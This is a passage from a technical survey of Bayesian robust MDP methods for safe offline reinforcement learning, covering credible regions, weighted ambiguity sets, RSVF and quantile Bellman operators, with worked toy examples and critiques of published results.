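With three successors, the L1 distance between a sample and the centre is twice the largest deviation, because the deviations sum to zero and the largest is therefore as big as the other two combined. The opponent can move an amount of probability equal to half the radius. At 90% confidence, the largest deviation exceeds this amount in only 10% of posterior samples.

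Under the flat prior, the posterior is a Dirichlet with parameters (4, 3, 6), and this amount is 0.25. The posterior mean of the return is 0.46, so the bound is 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21. The table gives the results for all the priors from the previous section.

| Prior | Centre of the set (third successor) | Bound on the return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (distribution-free set) | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Flat (1, 1, 1) | 0.46 | 0.21 |
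| Accurate (6, 4, 10) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Wrong (4, 2, 14) | 0.63 | 0.48 |

The rise from 0.03 to 0.21 comes from measuring how wide the posterior actually is instead of guarding against every environment. The flat prior adds little knowledge of the environment and even pulls the estimated return down. The guarantee also changes from a frequentist one to a Bayesian one that depends on accepting the flat prior.

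Prior knowledge raises the bound further, from 0.21 to 0.33. About a third of this rise comes from the centre, which moves up by 0.04, and the rest comes from the smaller radius. The wrong prior gives the highest bound, which for this dataset is still just below the true return of 0.5.

If all three states of the original problem are uncertain, each set gets a third of δ, and the flat prior's bound falls from 0.21 to 0.15. The same change reduced the distribution-free bound to 0.

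Even so, the credible region is more conservative than necessary. Under the flat prior, the posterior probability that the return is below 0.21 is about 2.4%, although the user would have accepted 10%. The gap arises because the region has to include harmless samples, in which the third successor is more likely than expected, and samples that only shift probability between the two worthless successors.

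The radius of the credible region also grows with the number of states. If the posterior spreads evenly over S successors and has a total count N much larger than S, the typical L1 distance from the centre is about 0.8·√(S/N). The dominant term of the distribution-free radius is about 1.2·√(S/n), where n is the number of observations. If the prior adds little to the count, the Bayesian radius is about a third smaller, but it grows at the same rate. The credible region is much smaller when the posterior concentrates on a few successors, because the radius then depends mostly on those few.

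### Changing the shape of the set

Weighting the distance can reduce the waste. Behzadian and colleagues give each successor i a positive weight w(i) and define the distance between p and p̄ as the sum of w(i)·|p(i) − p̄(i)|. Changing the probability of a successor with a large weight then uses up more of the distance the opponent is allowed.

They justify this with a bound on how much the robust MDP can lose. Let y* be the best value of the percentile criterion and ρ̂ the robust return. For δ below one half,

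0 ≤ y* − ρ̂ ≤ (largest span of any set) / (1 − γ)

The span of a set is the difference between the highest and lowest average value of the next state under its distributions. The value z(i) of successor i includes the reward for reaching it. Two sets with the same posterior probability and about the same volume can have very different spans. A good set is narrow in the direction in which the average value changes, and it can be wide in directions that leave the average value unchanged.

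Minimising the span exactly is hard, so they minimise an upper limit on it. Within a budget ψ, the opponent can change the average value by at most

ψ · max |z(i) − λ| / w(i)

with the maximum over all successors. Any constant λ is allowed, because the deviations sum to zero and subtracting a constant from every value changes nothing. With the squares of the weights fixed to sum to 1, the limit is lowest when all the ratios are equal, so the best weight for each successor is proportional to |z(i) − λ|.

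The method first solves the ordinary MDP at the posterior mean to get approximate values. It then sets the weights and recomputes the radius from the posterior samples using the new distance. Recomputing the radius keeps the bound safe, because the final set then holds the required posterior probability however poor the weights are. The radius should be no larger than this requirement demands, since a larger one can only increase the span. The frequentist version is more delicate, because its inequalities require weights that do not depend on the data used for the radius.

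Behzadian and colleagues illustrate the gain with a Dirichlet posterior with parameters (10, 10, 1) over three successor states with values 0.25, 0.25 and −1. At 80% confidence, they report a guarantee of −0.06 with equal weights and 0.16 with weights proportional to (0.25, 0.25, 1). The second figure cannot be right, because the 20% quantile of the return is 0.15 and no set that holds 80% of the posterior can guarantee more than that. Direct calculation gives about 0 with equal weights and 0.08 with the unequal weights, so the gain is real but smaller than reported.

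The choice of λ matters in this example, where the weights (0.25, 0.25, 1) correspond to λ = 0. An earlier workshop paper, *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019), shows that setting λ to the midpoint between the highest and lowest values gives the tightest bound when the weights are equal. But if the successors take only two different values, as in the toy problem with values 0, 0 and 1, the midpoint is equally far from both, so all the weights are equal and the set does not change.

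The L∞ distance, the largest weighted deviation of any single successor, does better there. Its best weights are proportional to the cube root of |z(i) − λ|, and Russel and colleagues set λ to the median value, here 0. All the weight then falls on the third successor, and the set no longer restricts how the other two share the remaining probability. The bound rises from 0.21 to 0.24 under the flat prior and from 0.33 to 0.35 under the accurate one. The set is still symmetric, so half of the 10% of samples it may leave out are ones in which the return is better than expected.

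Weights also fix how the plain L1 set handles impossible transitions. If the prior gives a successor zero probability, no posterior sample ever reaches it, but an L1 ball around the posterior mean still contains distributions that give it positive probability. The opponent will use them if that successor is bad. Behzadian and colleagues give such successors infinite weight, which removes those distributions from the set. Without this step, the user loses part of the benefit of encoding impossible transitions in the prior.

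In experiments on five standard problems at 95% confidence, they measured how far the guarantee fell short of the best return at the posterior mean, as a fraction of that return. Optimised L1 weights reduced this shortfall by a factor of 2.8 on (geometric) average. The results varied widely:

| Problem | Equal weights | Optimised weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RiverSwim (6 states) | 0.60 | 0.25 |
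| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 |

In the population problem, the shortfall is still nearly twice the return, so a better shape does not always make a bound useful. The workshop paper found a larger effect in RiverSwim, where weighting with 100 observations per state and action raised the Bayesian L1 guarantee from 2,278 to 21,591, but the corresponding distribution-free guarantee only from 490 to 655.

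### Beta intervals for safe policy improvement

Another way to simplify the set is to break each transition into yes-or-no questions, so that every uncertain quantity is a single probability. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea for safe policy improvement. There, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy's return must be no more than ζ below that of the behaviour policy, which collected the data.

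They start from an algorithm by Laroche and co-authors called SPIBB, which departs from the behaviour policy only at state-action pairs with more than N observations. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, give its guarantee. The loss is at most

(4·Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) )

where Vmax is a bound on the size of the return. The 2^S is the same count of subsets as in the distribution-free radius, and it has the same effect on the number of observations needed. Scholl and colleagues tested such guarantees and concluded that they need huge amounts of data to be useful.

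Wienhöft and colleagues remove the 2^S by rewriting the MDP so that no action has more than two successors. In the toy problem, the action leads to the first successor with probability 0.3 and to an auxiliary state with probability 0.7. From the auxiliary state, the process moves to the second successor with probability 0.2/0.7 or to the third with probability 0.5/0.7. The third successor's probability is still 0.7 · 0.5/0.7 = 0.5. Auxiliary states give no reward and apply no discount, so each policy's return is unchanged.

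The ten observations split in the same way, into three and seven for the first question and two and five for the second. An action with k successors needs k − 2 auxiliary states, which brings the total number of states to at most S²A, but the 2^S becomes 2², and the logarithm in the guarantee becomes log(8S²A²/δ). Nobody has to carry out the transformation in practice, because it serves only to prove that the original algorithm needs fewer observations than the old formula requires.

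With only two outcomes, a Dirichlet prior reduces to a Beta distribution with two counts, α1 and α2. After n observations, the posterior is a Beta whose parameters sum to n + α1 + α2. For a given sum, the posterior is widest when the two parameters are equal, so the width of the equal case is a limit that holds for any split of the data. Writing h for half the sum, the limit is

1 − 2·q

where q is the δ′/2 quantile of a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to h, and δ′ is the share of δ given to this question. The variance of that distribution is 1/(4(n + α1 + α2 + 1)), so the width falls roughly as one over the square root of n + α1 + α2. For ten observations and δ′ = 0.1, the width is 0.46 with a flat prior and 0.30 with a prior worth 20 observations.

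Setting both prior counts to zero gives an interval width of 0.50. Wienhöft and colleagues propose this setting for users with no information about the prior. It is the cautious choice because any positive counts make the interval narrower. The width is therefore an upper bound on the interval's size, although they call it a lower bound.

As with the Dirichlet posteriors in the toy problem, a wrong prior narrows the interval as much as an accurate one of the same strength. This matters because the improvement guarantee uses the interval's width to bound the L1 distance between the true probabilities and the *observed frequencies*. For two outcomes, this distance is twice the difference in either probability, so the bound is valid only if the observed frequency is at the centre of the interval. It is close to the centre when the prior is weak and there is plenty of data, but a strong prior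 that disagrees with the data can move the interval well away from the observed frequency.

Wienhöft and colleagues estimate how many observations the two-successor transformation saves in a problem with four actions, γ = 0.95, returns of at most 1, 90% confidence and an allowed loss of 0.1. They report a tenfold saving for around a hundred states, but their formulas give a smaller one. For 100 states, the old guarantee requires about 100 million observations per state-action pair, the two-successor version about 21 million, and the Beta version about 16 million. The saving from the two-successor transformation reaches a factor of 10 at about 250 states and keeps growing, because the new requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

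They acknowledge that collecting more than 10 million observations per pair is infeasible. In their experiments, they pick a feasible threshold N for SPIBB, as is usual, and then calculate the lower thresholds that their formulas allow for the same loss. In a grid world with 25 states, the Beta version began to improve on the behaviour policy with datasets about half as large as SPIBB needed.

An informative prior adds almost nothing to this guarantee. The width depends only on n + α1 + α2, so each prior count replaces one real observation. A prior equivalent to 20 observations would reduce the requirement of 16 million observations by 20.

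## Tighter bounds fitted to the value function

Under the flat prior, the credible region's bound for the toy problem has only a 2.4% posterior probability of being false, although the user had accepted 10%. Reshaping the region reduces this difference. Petrik and Russell drop the credible region, because a set that contains the true transition probabilities with 95% probability is more than a 95% bound on the return requires.

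### Protecting one value function instead of all of them

A robust calculation ends with a single value function v̂. By the lemma behind all of these bounds, v̂ is safe if, in every state, its average under the distribution the opponent picks is no higher than its average under the true distribution. Write p·v for the average of v under p, and p* for the true distribution of one state-action pair. With the minimum taken over the ambiguity set, a credible region ensures that

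Prob[ min p·v ≤ p*·v for every v ] ≥ 1 − δ

whereas safety requires only

Prob[ min p·v̂ ≤ p*·v̂ ] ≥ 1 − δ

A posterior sample that violates the inequality for some other value function counts against the first condition but not the second. This is why the credible region in the toy problem had to be large enough to include harmless samples.

The second condition is enough only in the Bayesian reading, where the dataset is fixed, so v̂ is a constant and only p* is random. For the same reason, a Bayesian user can search over policies without a bound that covers them all. In the frequentist reading, v̂ varies with the dataset and can depend on the same sampling errors that the bound is supposed to guard against.

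In a variant of the toy problem, the user bets on one of the three successors before acting and earns 1 if the process goes there. Each bet corresponds to a value function that is 1 at the chosen successor and 0 at the other two. Suppose the three successors' true probabilities are equal. If the user chooses the bet before seeing the data, an exact 90% binomial bound from ten transitions is false in 7.7% of datasets. If the user instead bets on the most frequent successor in the data, the bound is false in 23% of datasets, because that successor's share of the data tends to exceed its true probability.

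A Bayesian user can choose which successor to bound after seeing the data. Given the dataset, the most frequent successor is a particular successor, and the 10% quantile of the posterior for its probability is a lower bound that fails with posterior probability 10%, whatever the reason for choosing it. That 10% is an average over environments drawn from the prior, and the bound fails more often in some of them. With the flat prior and three equally likely successors, it is also false in 23% of datasets. Petrik and Russell therefore warn that their method does not work for anyone who needs a frequentist guarantee.

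### Why intersecting the best sets fails

If the value function v were known in advance, the best ambiguity set would be the set of all distributions p with p·v ≥ g(v), where g(v) is the lower quantile of p*·v over the posterior at the failure probability allowed for this state-action pair. This set is the intersection of a half-space with the probability simplex, and the worst-case value of p·v over it is exactly g(v).

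The value function v is not known in advance, but building this half-space for every possible v and keeping only the distributions that lie in all of them is usually unsafe. Suppose an action always leads to the same successor, but the user does not know which of 20 it is, so each has posterior probability 5%. The value function that is 0 at the first successor and 1 at the others has an average of 1 with probability 95%. Its 10% quantile is therefore 1, and its half-space excludes every distribution that gives the first successor any probability. The same applies to each of the other successors. After 19 of these half-spaces, the only distribution left is the one that always leads to the twentieth successor. For a value function that is 1 at that successor and 0 elsewhere, the set then gives a lower bound of 1, which is correct with probability 5%. Adding the twentieth half-space leaves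 the set empty.

The general reason is that the worst case over a fixed set is always a concave function of v, while a quantile may not be concave. Petrik and Russell therefore look for a set that works for a few value functions that might be the right one.

### The RSVF algorithm

Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, introduced the algorithm and called it RSVF, for "robustification with sensible value functions". It relies on the half-space on the other side of the same boundary:

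K(v) = all distributions p with p·v ≤ g(v)

Here g(v) is the lower δ/(SA) quantile, so p*·v is at least g(v) with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA). To estimate it, one draws distributions from the posterior, averages v under each, sorts the averages and reads off the value with a share δ/(SA) below it. (Both versions of the later paper label this quantile 1 − δ/(SA) at some point. Anyone who implements that literally takes the upper quantile and gets a bound that is almost always false.)

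An ambiguity set is safe for v, at this pair's share of δ, exactly when it contains a point of K(v). In that case, the lowest average in the set is at most g(v), and the true average is at least g(v) with the required probability. Otherwise, every distribution in the set has an average above g(v), and the guarantee fails because g(v) is the highest number that the true average reaches with the required probability.

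A safe set therefore only has to extend far enough in the right direction, and doesn't have to contain the true transition probabilities, or even plausible ones. For a list of value functions, RSVF uses the smallest L1 ball that intersects K(v) for every v on the list, and finds its centre and radius with a linear program.

Petrik and Russell draw this ball for the toy problem with the flat prior and the value functions (0, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0). The half-space for the first contains the distributions that give the third successor a probability of at most 0.29. The half-space for the second contains those with an average value of at most 0.55. No distribution is in both. The smallest ball that touches both half-spaces has a radius of about 0.16, compared with 0.50 for the credible region, and one possible centre is (0.08, 0.55, 0.37). This ball is safe for both value functions even though it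 contains neither the posterior mean, (0.31, 0.23, 0.46), nor the true distribution, (0.3, 0.2, 0.5).

It is badly unsafe for others. For the value function (0, 1, 0), the same ball gives a bound of 0.47, when the true value is 0.2. This is why RSVF has to check that the value function it ends up with is one that its sets protect. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick an initial value function and put it on the list.
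2. For each state and action, find the smallest L1 ball that touches K(v) for every v on the list.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a policy and a new value function v̂.
4. If the ball for every state and action touches K(v̂), stop and return the policy and its robust return. Otherwise add v̂ to the list and go back to step 2.

The sets determine v̂, and v̂ determines which sets are safe, so RSVF guesses and then checks the guess. The check takes little extra computation because solving the robust MDP already yields the lowest average of v̂ over each ball, which then only needs to be compared with g(v̂).

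The definition of the ball doesn't always determine its center. With a single value function on the list, any point of K(v) satisfies the definition as a ball of radius zero, but a point deep inside K(v) gives a needlessly low bound. In the toy problem, a distribution that never reaches the third successor qualifies and gives a bound of 0. A sensible implementation takes a point on the boundary, which gives 0.29.

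### What RSVF guarantees

The safety theorem applies when the algorithm stops by itself. In that case, the robust return is at or below the policy's true return with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

The final check ensures that the ball for each state and action touches K(v̂), so the opponent's average of v̂ is at most the true average with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA). By the union bound, this holds for all SA pairs with probability 1 − δ. Multiplying both sides by the discount and adding the rewards gives the condition of the lemma, which implies v̂ ≤ v. The proof doesn't use the earlier entries on the list, so a poor initial guess can make the method slower or the bound looser, but it can't make the bound unsafe.

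The theorem's proof treats v̂ as a constant given the dataset, but a v̂ computed from posterior samples also depends on which samples were drawn. If the algorithm uses the same samples to estimate quantiles and to pick actions with high estimates, the estimates for those actions will tend to be slightly too high, for the same reason that the most frequent successor was a bad choice. Testing the finished v̂ on fresh samples removes the problem and takes little computation.

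The theorem does not establish how tight the bound is. Petrik and Russell remark that one can construct priors for which the improvement over credible regions is arbitrarily large or arbitrarily small, and they leave the analysis of tightness to later work.

It also does not guarantee that the algorithm stops. Each round protects one more value function, but the enlarged sets lead to a new v̂, which may also be unprotected. The published version switches every pair to credible regions after 100 rounds. This is safe because credible regions protect every value function, but it gives the looser bound. The preprint suggests switching only the pairs that failed the check, which keeps more of the gain. However, the changed sets lead to yet another v̂, and the remaining balls have to pass the check for that one as well. Repeating the check and switching any pair that fails terminates after at most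 SA switches.

### A quantile inside the Bellman equation

If g(v) is the best guarantee for v, one can also do without the sets and put the quantile directly into the Bellman equation. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the value-at-risk Bellman operator:

(Tv)(s) = the maximum, over all actions a, of the lower α-quantile of Σ p(s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′) )

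The quantile is over the posterior for the transition probabilities p, and the reward may now depend on the next state.

This resolves the circularity, because the update recomputes the quantile each time the value function changes. Repeated updates also converge to a single fixed point v̂ from any starting point, because the operator is a contraction. To see this, suppose two value functions differ by at most c in every state. Adding c to all values raises every average, and therefore every quantile, by γc, and raising only some of the values never lowers a quantile, so the two functions differ by at most γc after one update.

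At the same α, no ambiguity set that passes RSVF's check can give a higher bound than this fixed point. Passing the check means that the robust update of RSVF's v̂ is at or below the quantile update of v̂ in every state. Repeatedly applying the quantile update to v̂ can then only raise it until it reaches the fixed point. The same argument applies to credible regions. A user with posterior samples therefore has little reason to run RSVF, though its analysis explains why the quantile is enough.

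Lobo and colleagues set α to δ/S, where RSVF used δ/(SA). Given the dataset, the policy takes one action in each state, so only S of the SA inequalities matter. The union bound over these S inequalities gives a total failure probability of at most δ. In a problem with 20 states, two actions and 90% confidence, α is 0.005 rather than 0.0025. The proof covers policies that take one action per state, as those returned by the algorithm do. As with RSVF, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ for each policy separately.

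### The sampling algorithm

The algorithm draws M environments from the posterior and sets all values to zero. In each round, for every state and action, it computes the one-step value under each of the M environments and takes the α-quantile, using a selection algorithm to avoid sorting the whole list. Each state's new value is the highest quantile among its actions. The algorithm stops when the values change by less than ε(1 − γ)/γ in a round, which ensures that they are within ε of the fixed point for these samples.

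The work per round is proportional to S²AM, and the number of rounds is log_{1/γ}(r_max/(ε(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.95, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 149 rounds.

How many environments to draw depends on η, the posterior density of the one-step value at the quantile. To estimate one quantile to within ε with confidence 1 − ζ, Lobo and colleagues give, for small ε,

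M = log(2/ζ) / (2·η²·ε²)

In the toy problem with the flat prior, η is about 1.4, and the formula gives about 9,000 samples for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. This is conservative, since the usual normal approximation for sample quantiles gives about 1,700. When α is very small, the quantile lies far out in the tail, where η is small, so the formula requires many more samples. Credible regions have a similar problem because their radius is also a quantile in the tail.

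If the posterior is normal, the quantile can be computed without sorting, as the mean of the one-step value minus z standard deviations, where z is the upper α point of the standard normal distribution (1.28 for α = 0.1). This gives 0.29 in the toy problem, the same as the exact quantile to two decimals. For posteriors that are not normal but have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, replacing z with √(2·log(1/α)) gives a number that is guaranteed to be at or below the quantile. This bound is considerably looser. In the toy problem it is about 0.175, which is below the credible region's bound.

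### What the quantile gives in the toy problem

The toy problem has only one uncertain state-action pair, so the quantile bound is the 10% quantile of the third successor's posterior probability.

| Method | Flat prior | Accurate prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credible region, L1 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Credible region, weighted L∞ | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Quantile | 0.29 | 0.38 |

For this posterior, the bound cannot be tightened further, because the quantile is the highest number that the return reaches with 90% posterior probability. If all three states of the original problem are uncertain, α falls to 0.033 and the flat prior's bound falls to 0.22, compared with 0.15 for the credible region.

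The flat prior gives 0.29. An exact binomial calculation without any prior gives nearly the same figure, 0.27, if the user decides before seeing the data that only the third successor matters. Most of the increase from the distribution-free 0.03 to 0.29 therefore comes from protecting a single value function, and very little comes from the flat prior's assumptions about the environment. The benefit of the Bayesian reading is that the user can protect a value function computed from the data. The accurate prior adds actual knowledge of the environment, which raises the figure by another 0.09.

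Lobo and colleagues reuse the Dirichlet posterior with parameters (10, 10, 1) that Behzadian and colleagues used to illustrate weighted sets. At 80% confidence, they report 0.025 for the L1 credible region and 0.17 for the quantile. They estimated the region's radius from 100 posterior samples. The exact values are about 0 and 0.15, so both figures are slightly high, but the gap between them is about right. The weighted set gives 0.08, which closes about half of this gap.

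### How much the quantile bound can lose

In a problem with several uncertain states, the quantile bound is itself conservative. Lobo and colleagues bound its distance from y*, the best value of the percentile criterion:

y* − (quantile bound) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · (largest difference between two quantiles of the one-step value)

The largest difference is taken over all states and actions. The lower quantile is at level δ/S and the upper one at level 1 − (1 − δ)/S. With S = 20 states and 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), these are the 0.5% and 95.5% quantiles. With only one state, both levels equal δ and the bound is tight.

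With γ = 0.95, the factor in front is 20. If the one-step value of some action is uncertain by 0.1 between these quantiles, the theorem permits a loss of 2 in the return, which in many problems makes it uninformative. It is more useful for showing how the loss behaves with a large dataset. When the posterior is close to normal, the loss is at most

√( 8·log(S/δ) ) · σ / ( (1 − γ)·√N )

where N is the number of observations and σ/√N is the largest posterior standard deviation of any one-step value. The loss vanishes as N grows, and the number of states enters directly only through the square root of a logarithm. Going from 100 states to 1,000 at 90% confidence raises that factor by 15%.

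The operator still treats states and actions separately, so it ignores correlations between them, just as rectangular ambiguity sets do. Lobo and colleagues call this the main limitation and consider it infeasible to build a tractable quantile operator that accounts for these correlations.

### Why credible regions get worse with more states

The advantage over credible regions grows with the number of successors. The underlying result comes from Gupta's *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2015). Distributionally robust optimization chooses a single decision, such as how much stock to order, that must satisfy a constraint for every distribution in an ambiguity set. Gupta looks for the smallest convex ambiguity set such that any decision satisfying the constraint for every distribution in the set also satisfies it under the true distribution with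 posterior probability 1 − δ.

With limited data, such a smallest set need not exist, as the action with 20 possible successors shows. With plenty of data, it does exist under mild assumptions. The posterior is then nearly normal, and the quantile of p·v is its mean minus z standard deviations. This is a concave function of v, so the half-spaces for all value functions intersect in an ellipsoid that extends z standard deviations from the centre in every direction.

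A credible region of the same ellipsoidal shape has to be larger. In a normal cloud with d dimensions, a typical point lies about √d standard deviations from the centre, because deviations in all d directions add up. An ellipsoid that contains 90% of the points must therefore have a radius of roughly √d, even though in any single direction 90% of them lie above the point 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. Transition probabilities to S successors have S − 1 free dimensions, and the exact ratio of the two radii is

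√( χ² ) / z

where χ² is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. At α = 0.1, the ratio grows as follows:

| Successors | Credible ellipsoid's radius relative to the quantile set's |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 25 |

Lobo and colleagues adapt Gupta's theorem to show that any credible region, whatever its shape, must extend at least this much further than the quantile set in at least one direction. That direction need not be the one that matters for the policy's value, so weighted regions can do better than the table suggests. For the popular sets based on φ-divergences, such as relative entropy, Gupta proves that the excess is of order √d in every direction. In the toy problem, the L1 credible region reaches about 1.5 times as far below the posterior mean as the quantile does.

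The formal result assumes enough data to make the prior's influence negligible, but a similar ratio should also apply to strong priors. The geometry depends only on the posterior being close to normal, and a Dirichlet posterior is close to normal when every plausible successor has a large total count, whether the counts come from observations or from the prior. The ratio is less reliable when many successors have counts near zero.

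Gupta's argument also requires the constraint to be concave in the unknown parameters. He proves that a set that works for even one particular convex quadratic function must be about as large as the frequentist sets. A single Bellman update meets the requirement because it is linear in the transition probabilities. The return over many steps generally does not, because it multiplies transition probabilities together. This is a reason to apply the quantile one state at a time and combine the states with the union bound, which widens the margin only modestly. Under a normal posterior at 90% confidence, the level δ/S corresponds to 3.1 standard deviations for 100 states and 3.7 for 1,000.

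For users who want coverage, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* also shows that, under mild assumptions, decisions based on Gupta's smaller sets satisfy the true constraint with high frequentist probability once the dataset is large. The bet on three equally likely successors shows that some assumption is necessary. In that example, the most frequent successor keeps changing as data are added, and the bound on it is false in nearly 30% of datasets, however large they are.

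Later work on Bayesian ambiguity sets for single decisions uses the posterior differently. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) points out that Gupta's approach uses the posterior to guide a search among candidate sets, but not to shape the sets themselves. RSVF works somewhat similarly, in that it checks each ball against the posterior.

### Mixing the mean with the tail

All of these methods target the percentile criterion. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, object that this criterion ignores both the policy's average return and how low the return falls in environments below the quantile. Two policies with the same 5% quantile count as equal even if one loses a little in the worst 5% of environments and the other loses everything.

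Their soft-robust criterion is

(1 − λ) · (mean return over the posterior) + λ · (mean return over the worst share δ of environments)

with λ between 0 and 1. The second mean is the conditional value-at-risk. It can't be higher than the quantile, so it is a safe return estimate in its own right. In the toy problem with the flat prior and δ = 0.1 it is 0.24, between the credible region's 0.21 and the quantile's 0.29.

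The mixture is not a safe estimate. In the toy problem with λ = 0.5, it is 0.35, and the return has a 21% posterior probability of being lower. A user can choose a policy by the soft-robust criterion, but still has to compute a quantile or a tail average for that policy to get a bound.

Optimizing this criterion is also NP-hard, and the best policy may have to randomize between actions. The paper gives two algorithms. One is a mixed-integer linear program that finds the best deterministic policy in small problems, and the other approximates the criterion with a robust MDP.

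With λ = 0 the criterion reduces to the posterior mean of the return, which still has an advantage over solving the MDP once at the average transition probabilities. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate normally favours policies whose estimates are too high. The paper proves that the optimal posterior mean return does not have this bias, because it is correct on average over environments drawn from the prior and datasets drawn from those environments. Like the quantile bound, this result assumes that the true environment is drawn from the user's prior.

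## How much tighter the bounds are in experiments

Three changes raise the toy problem's bound from 0.03 to 0.38. Replacing the distribution-free set with a posterior under a flat prior adds 0.18, fitting the calculation to the value function adds 0.08, and replacing the flat prior with the accurate one adds 0.09. These amounts depend on the order of the changes. If the flat prior is replaced before the calculation is fitted, the accurate prior adds 0.12 and the fitting adds 0.05.

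Changing the prior is the only change that adds knowledge about the environment, and the published experiments measure its effect least well. Petrik and Russell test flat priors on some problems and informative priors on others, while Lobo and colleagues use Dirichlet priors throughout. Neither paper tests both kinds of prior on the same problem.

### A single Bellman update

Petrik and Russell's first two tests have one state, one action and five possible successors, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These values are known in advance, so RSVF needs only one round and gives the quantile bound. For each dataset size, Petrik and Russell simulate 200 datasets and compute 95% bounds. They draw the true probabilities from the same prior the methods use.

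They record two numbers for each method. The violation rate is the share of datasets for which the bound is above the policy's true return. The second, which they call regret, is the average absolute difference between the bound and the return of the best policy under the true probabilities. With only one action, regret is the distance between the bound and the true return. In a full MDP, it also includes the return the robust policy loses by not being the best one. They publish the regrets as curves, which show the ranking of the methods more clearly than the size of the gaps.

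The first test uses a flat Dirichlet prior. The credible region gives tighter bounds than the distribution-free sets, including the smaller set for a known ranking, and RSVF's are tighter still. The posterior mean comes closest to the true return, but it doesn't work as a bound because it is too high about half the time. The violation rate is 0% for the credible region and the distribution-free sets, and about 5% for RSVF.

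The user accepted a violation rate of 5%, so a method with a rate of 0% could have reported higher bounds and stayed within that limit. For example, suppose 50 observations fall evenly on the five successors. The estimated return is then 3, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.19. The distribution-free set subtracts about 0.96 from this estimate, the credible region 0.71 and the quantile 0.31. A 95% bound needs to subtract only about 1.6 standard deviations, but the credible region subtracts 3.7. The posterior probability that its bound is false is therefore about 1 in 10,000, so we would expect no violations in 200 datasets.

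RSVF's 5% rate follows from the test's design, so it is a weaker result than it looks. If the truth is drawn from the prior and the value function is known, the truth falls below the posterior's 5% quantile in 5% of cases. The test confirms that the software works and that 1,000 posterior samples are enough to locate this quantile, but not that the rate would be 5% in any particular environment.

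The second test is the one-step inventory example, which has a normal prior on the mean demand. Petrik and Russell report that the credible region now does much better than the distribution-free sets, and that RSVF is again tighter. They found almost the same violation rates as in the first test.

To see what the informative prior contributes, one can compute the margins for this example under both kinds of prior. Suppose the shop has 50 days of sales that match a mean demand of 3, and the prior on the mean has a standard deviation of 0.5, which counts for four observations. The distribution-free set subtracts 0.58 from the estimated stock level. The Bayesian methods subtract approximately the following amounts:

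| Method | Flat Dirichlet prior | Normal demand model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credible region, L1 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Quantile | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The normal model cuts the credible region's margin by about 40%, but the quantile's by only about 15%. Knowing that demand follows a normal curve rules out most of the ways in which the five probabilities could be wrong. A credible region has to cover all of these ways, so it shrinks a lot. The quantile depends only on errors in the average stock level, and 50 observations determine that average almost as well without the normal curve. Prior knowledge and a fitted bound therefore partly substitute for each other, and a comparison that uses only credible regions will exaggerate the benefit of the prior. (With ten observations instead of 50, the four that the prior counts for would matter more.)

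The distribution-free sets are also a weak baseline. Petrik and Russell expect that Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the data, would tighten them. Part of the posterior's advantage in these tests may therefore be achievable without a prior.

### RiverSwim and the population model

The other two tests use whole decision problems. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem, a swimmer moves along a row of positions against a current. Petrik and Russell use a uniform Dirichlet prior over all states, 95% confidence and 100 repetitions. Each dataset contains the same number of transitions from every state. The credible region is only slightly better than the distribution-free sets, while RSVF is much better than the credible region.

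Petrik and Russell attribute the credible region's small gain to the uninformative prior. But their comparison also favours the distribution-free sets, because for those sets they assume that every unobserved successor is impossible. The swimmer can reach only neighbouring positions, so this is a good guess for most of the transitions it rules out. With six states and ten observations, the uniform prior instead gives each unobserved successor a probability of 1/16, including jumps across the whole river. A prior restricted to neighbouring positions would have made the comparison fairer and shown how much this simple piece of knowledge helps.

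Every robust method, including RSVF, has a violation rate of 0% in RiverSwim. A method with a true rate of 5% would have less than a 1% chance of producing no violations in 100 repetitions, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Petrik and Russell conclude that even RSVF is unnecessarily conservative here and suggest moving beyond L1 sets and rectangularity.

Rectangularity can make a bound much looser. The standard RiverSwim has six states and two actions, so each of the 12 state-action pairs gets a failure probability of 0.05/12, or about 0.4%. For a single state, this raises the margin from 1.6 to 2.6 standard deviations. The robust calculation then adds the margins as if the worst case occurred in all six states at once. If the states contributed equally and independently to the uncertainty about the return, the total margin would be 2.6 · √6, or about 6.5 standard deviations of the return,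 which is about four times the 1.6 that 95% confidence requires.

The population problem uses 90% confidence and the normal priors on the growth model. The credible region benefits from these priors, RSVF is tighter still, and every robust method still has a violation rate of 0%. A few parameters determine all the transitions, so errors in different states do tend to occur together, and adding their margins creates less unnecessary slack. But δ is still divided among 40 pairs, so even if all the errors occurred together, the bound would be false only about 0.25% of the time, when the user had accepted 10%.

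None of the four tests uses a seriously misleading informative prior. In the single updates, the truth is drawn from the prior. In the population problem, the prior uses the same growth mechanism as the environment. RiverSwim is a fixed environment that is unusual under its flat prior, but that prior is weak, and the bounds are so loose that they could still hold despite a moderate error.

### What value-at-risk policies earn

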